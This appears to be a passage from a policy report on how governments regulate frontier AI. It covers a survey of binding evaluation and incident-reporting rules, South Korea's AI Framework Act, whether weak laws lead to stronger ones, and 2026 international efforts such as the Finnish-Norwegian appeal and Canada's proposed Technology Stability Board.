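The search found 101 documents with 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, together more than half. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. The binding rules that exist seldom apply to the companies that build models. Britain's 12 binding provisions are all in laws on online safety and crime, and Brazil's concern its courts, elections and criminal offences.

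The paper's abstract lists sixteen jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas, but its conclusion lists fifteen. Taiwan may explain the difference, because one table shows it as having provisions on evaluation and the text says it has none. The count of sixteen also includes Chile, which has only a bill.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, but only six were in binding law. Ninety of the 136 let an organisation check its own model or system. Most named a kind of test without saying what result would count as a failure. Rules on incident reporting were even less developed, and ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own.

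Some of this comes from the EU, but other governments have mostly copied a part of the AI Act that is poorly suited to influencing frontier developers. Outside South Korea, they have adopted the Act's category of high-risk systems, which depends on how people use AI. No other jurisdiction in the sample has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. Frontier developers could therefore face more rules about medical devices or software used in hiring without any new duty to test their main models.

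Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would put binding duties on AI providers, but none has passed. One Chilean expert said that the Chilean government's revised bill closely followed the EU's AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

A country can also decide it doesn't need to copy the rules. An expert reviewer said Switzerland has no AI rules of its own because it relies on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. If developers already follow the Act in Switzerland, the country gains some protection without writing a law, although its government can't enforce the Act.

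The mapping is a limited test of EU influence. Schwab and colleagues built their four areas partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They chose the jurisdictions for variety rather than at random, and left out defence and national security. They also recorded what documents require, without checking compliance. Japan, for example, has no binding rules in the sample, but an expert told them that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

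### South Korea's law

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the sample with binding, economy-wide duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its parliament passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026.

The law combines EU and American approaches. Like the AI Act, it has special rules for uses that can seriously affect people, such as medical care and hiring, and it makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

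But the Korean category is much narrower than the EU's. It covers a model only if training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the model is among the most advanced of its time, and it could seriously affect people's lives or rights. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would carry systemic-risk duties in the EU but fall outside the Korean category. Schwab and colleagues found no South Korean developer above the threshold in July 2026, so for now the strictest Korean duties would apply only to foreign companies.

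Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Korea's law requires developers to evaluate their models. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the Korean law as one. The wording of Article 30 supports the abstract, because companies offering AI for high-impact uses need only "endeavour" to have it verified or certified beforehand, and a company could try and fail without breaking the law. The law's separate duty to assess risks is firmer, though it doesn't specify the adversarial testing that the EU requires.

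South Korea's penalties are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a developer that neglects its risk assessment can be fined only after disobeying an order to correct the problem. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea has therefore copied much of the structure of European regulation, but without the large fines that might make a frontier developer take it seriously.

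### Do weak rules lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of modest rules often see them as a first step. Politicians who have voted for one AI law may find it easier to vote for another. Weak rules can also produce evidence for stronger ones, because alarming behaviour is more likely to become public if developers must publish test results and cannot punish whistleblowers. A new regulator or testing institute can learn what works before it gets more power.

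A weak rule could also make a strong one less likely, because politicians can say that they have already dealt with the problem. Campaigners who spend years on a disclosure law have less time to argue for limits on development, though an organisation loses little time if it only endorses a bill that others are already promoting.

Psychologists have studied a similar tendency in individuals, called the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. Later results were much less impressive. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), a review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, found mixed evidence, with some experiments pointing the other way. Legislatures also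 differ from householders because they face lobbyists and elections, and their members change.

A weak law can lead to a stronger one or stay weak for decades. The United States banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines in 1906 but did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe. Congress added that requirement in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. The 1906 law had given the government an agency that could enforce the stronger rules, but the deaths did more to get the 1938 law passed. By contrast, Congress did not strengthen a 1976 law on toxic chemicals until 2016, 25 years after a court overturned most of the government's ban on asbestos.

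AI laws have also become both stricter and weaker. New York weakened its bill to match California's law, Illinois went further than either state, and the EU has both tightened and postponed parts of the AI Act. Weak rules seem most useful when they create something a later law can build on, such as a reporting system or a skilled regulator, but they don't reliably create the political will to use it.

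### Attempts to act together in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 led several governments to seek common rules instead of waiting for others to copy their own. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal during the week of the UN General Assembly. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, which makes three demands:

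- companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access;
- governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 by 25 September.

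The United States and China did not join the appeal. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were also missing from the launch list. The Netherlands and Germany, which host ASML and its mirror supplier Zeiss, signed. But the appeal contains no trade penalties and is much milder than the proposed coalition to stop superintelligence.

Canada has proposed a more specific body, the Technology Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney raised the idea of a new organisation with other leaders, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, then met his counterparts (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). Solomon has been working on it with the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). He was still pressing for the board in December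 and said it had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 group of large economies created it in 2009, after the financial crisis. It recommends standards for banks and other financial firms, and its members put them into their own laws and review each other's progress. It cannot force a member to comply. But the United States and China both belong to it, so the governments with power over the largest banks help write the standards. An AI board without those two countries could coordinate testing and share warnings among its members, but its standards would not reach most frontier developers through their own governments.

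A third effort, the Paris call for AI safety and security, directly involved some developers. The governments and companies that backed it on 9 November pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). They included Canada, Finland, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The pledge is closer to the company promises of May 2024 than to a treaty. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

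The EU has renewed its own push for a global agreement since the American midterm elections. According to Uuk, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees working with the new Congress as an opening but expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November also asked them to back Canada's board, which would join two so far separate efforts.

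Washington has shown little interest. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that it was rejecting any push to regulate AI in the week of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. A year earlier Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China says it supports international governance but has not joined the Finnish and Norwegian effort. In July 2025 it proposed a rival institution, a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

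The signatories could meet some of their own demands without either power. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed the September appeal for mandatory testing, and all six are in Schwab and colleagues' sample. None legally requires a developer to test a general-purpose model before selling it there. If they adopted the EU's requirement, a developer could use one set of tests for all these markets and would have more to lose by refusing to test.
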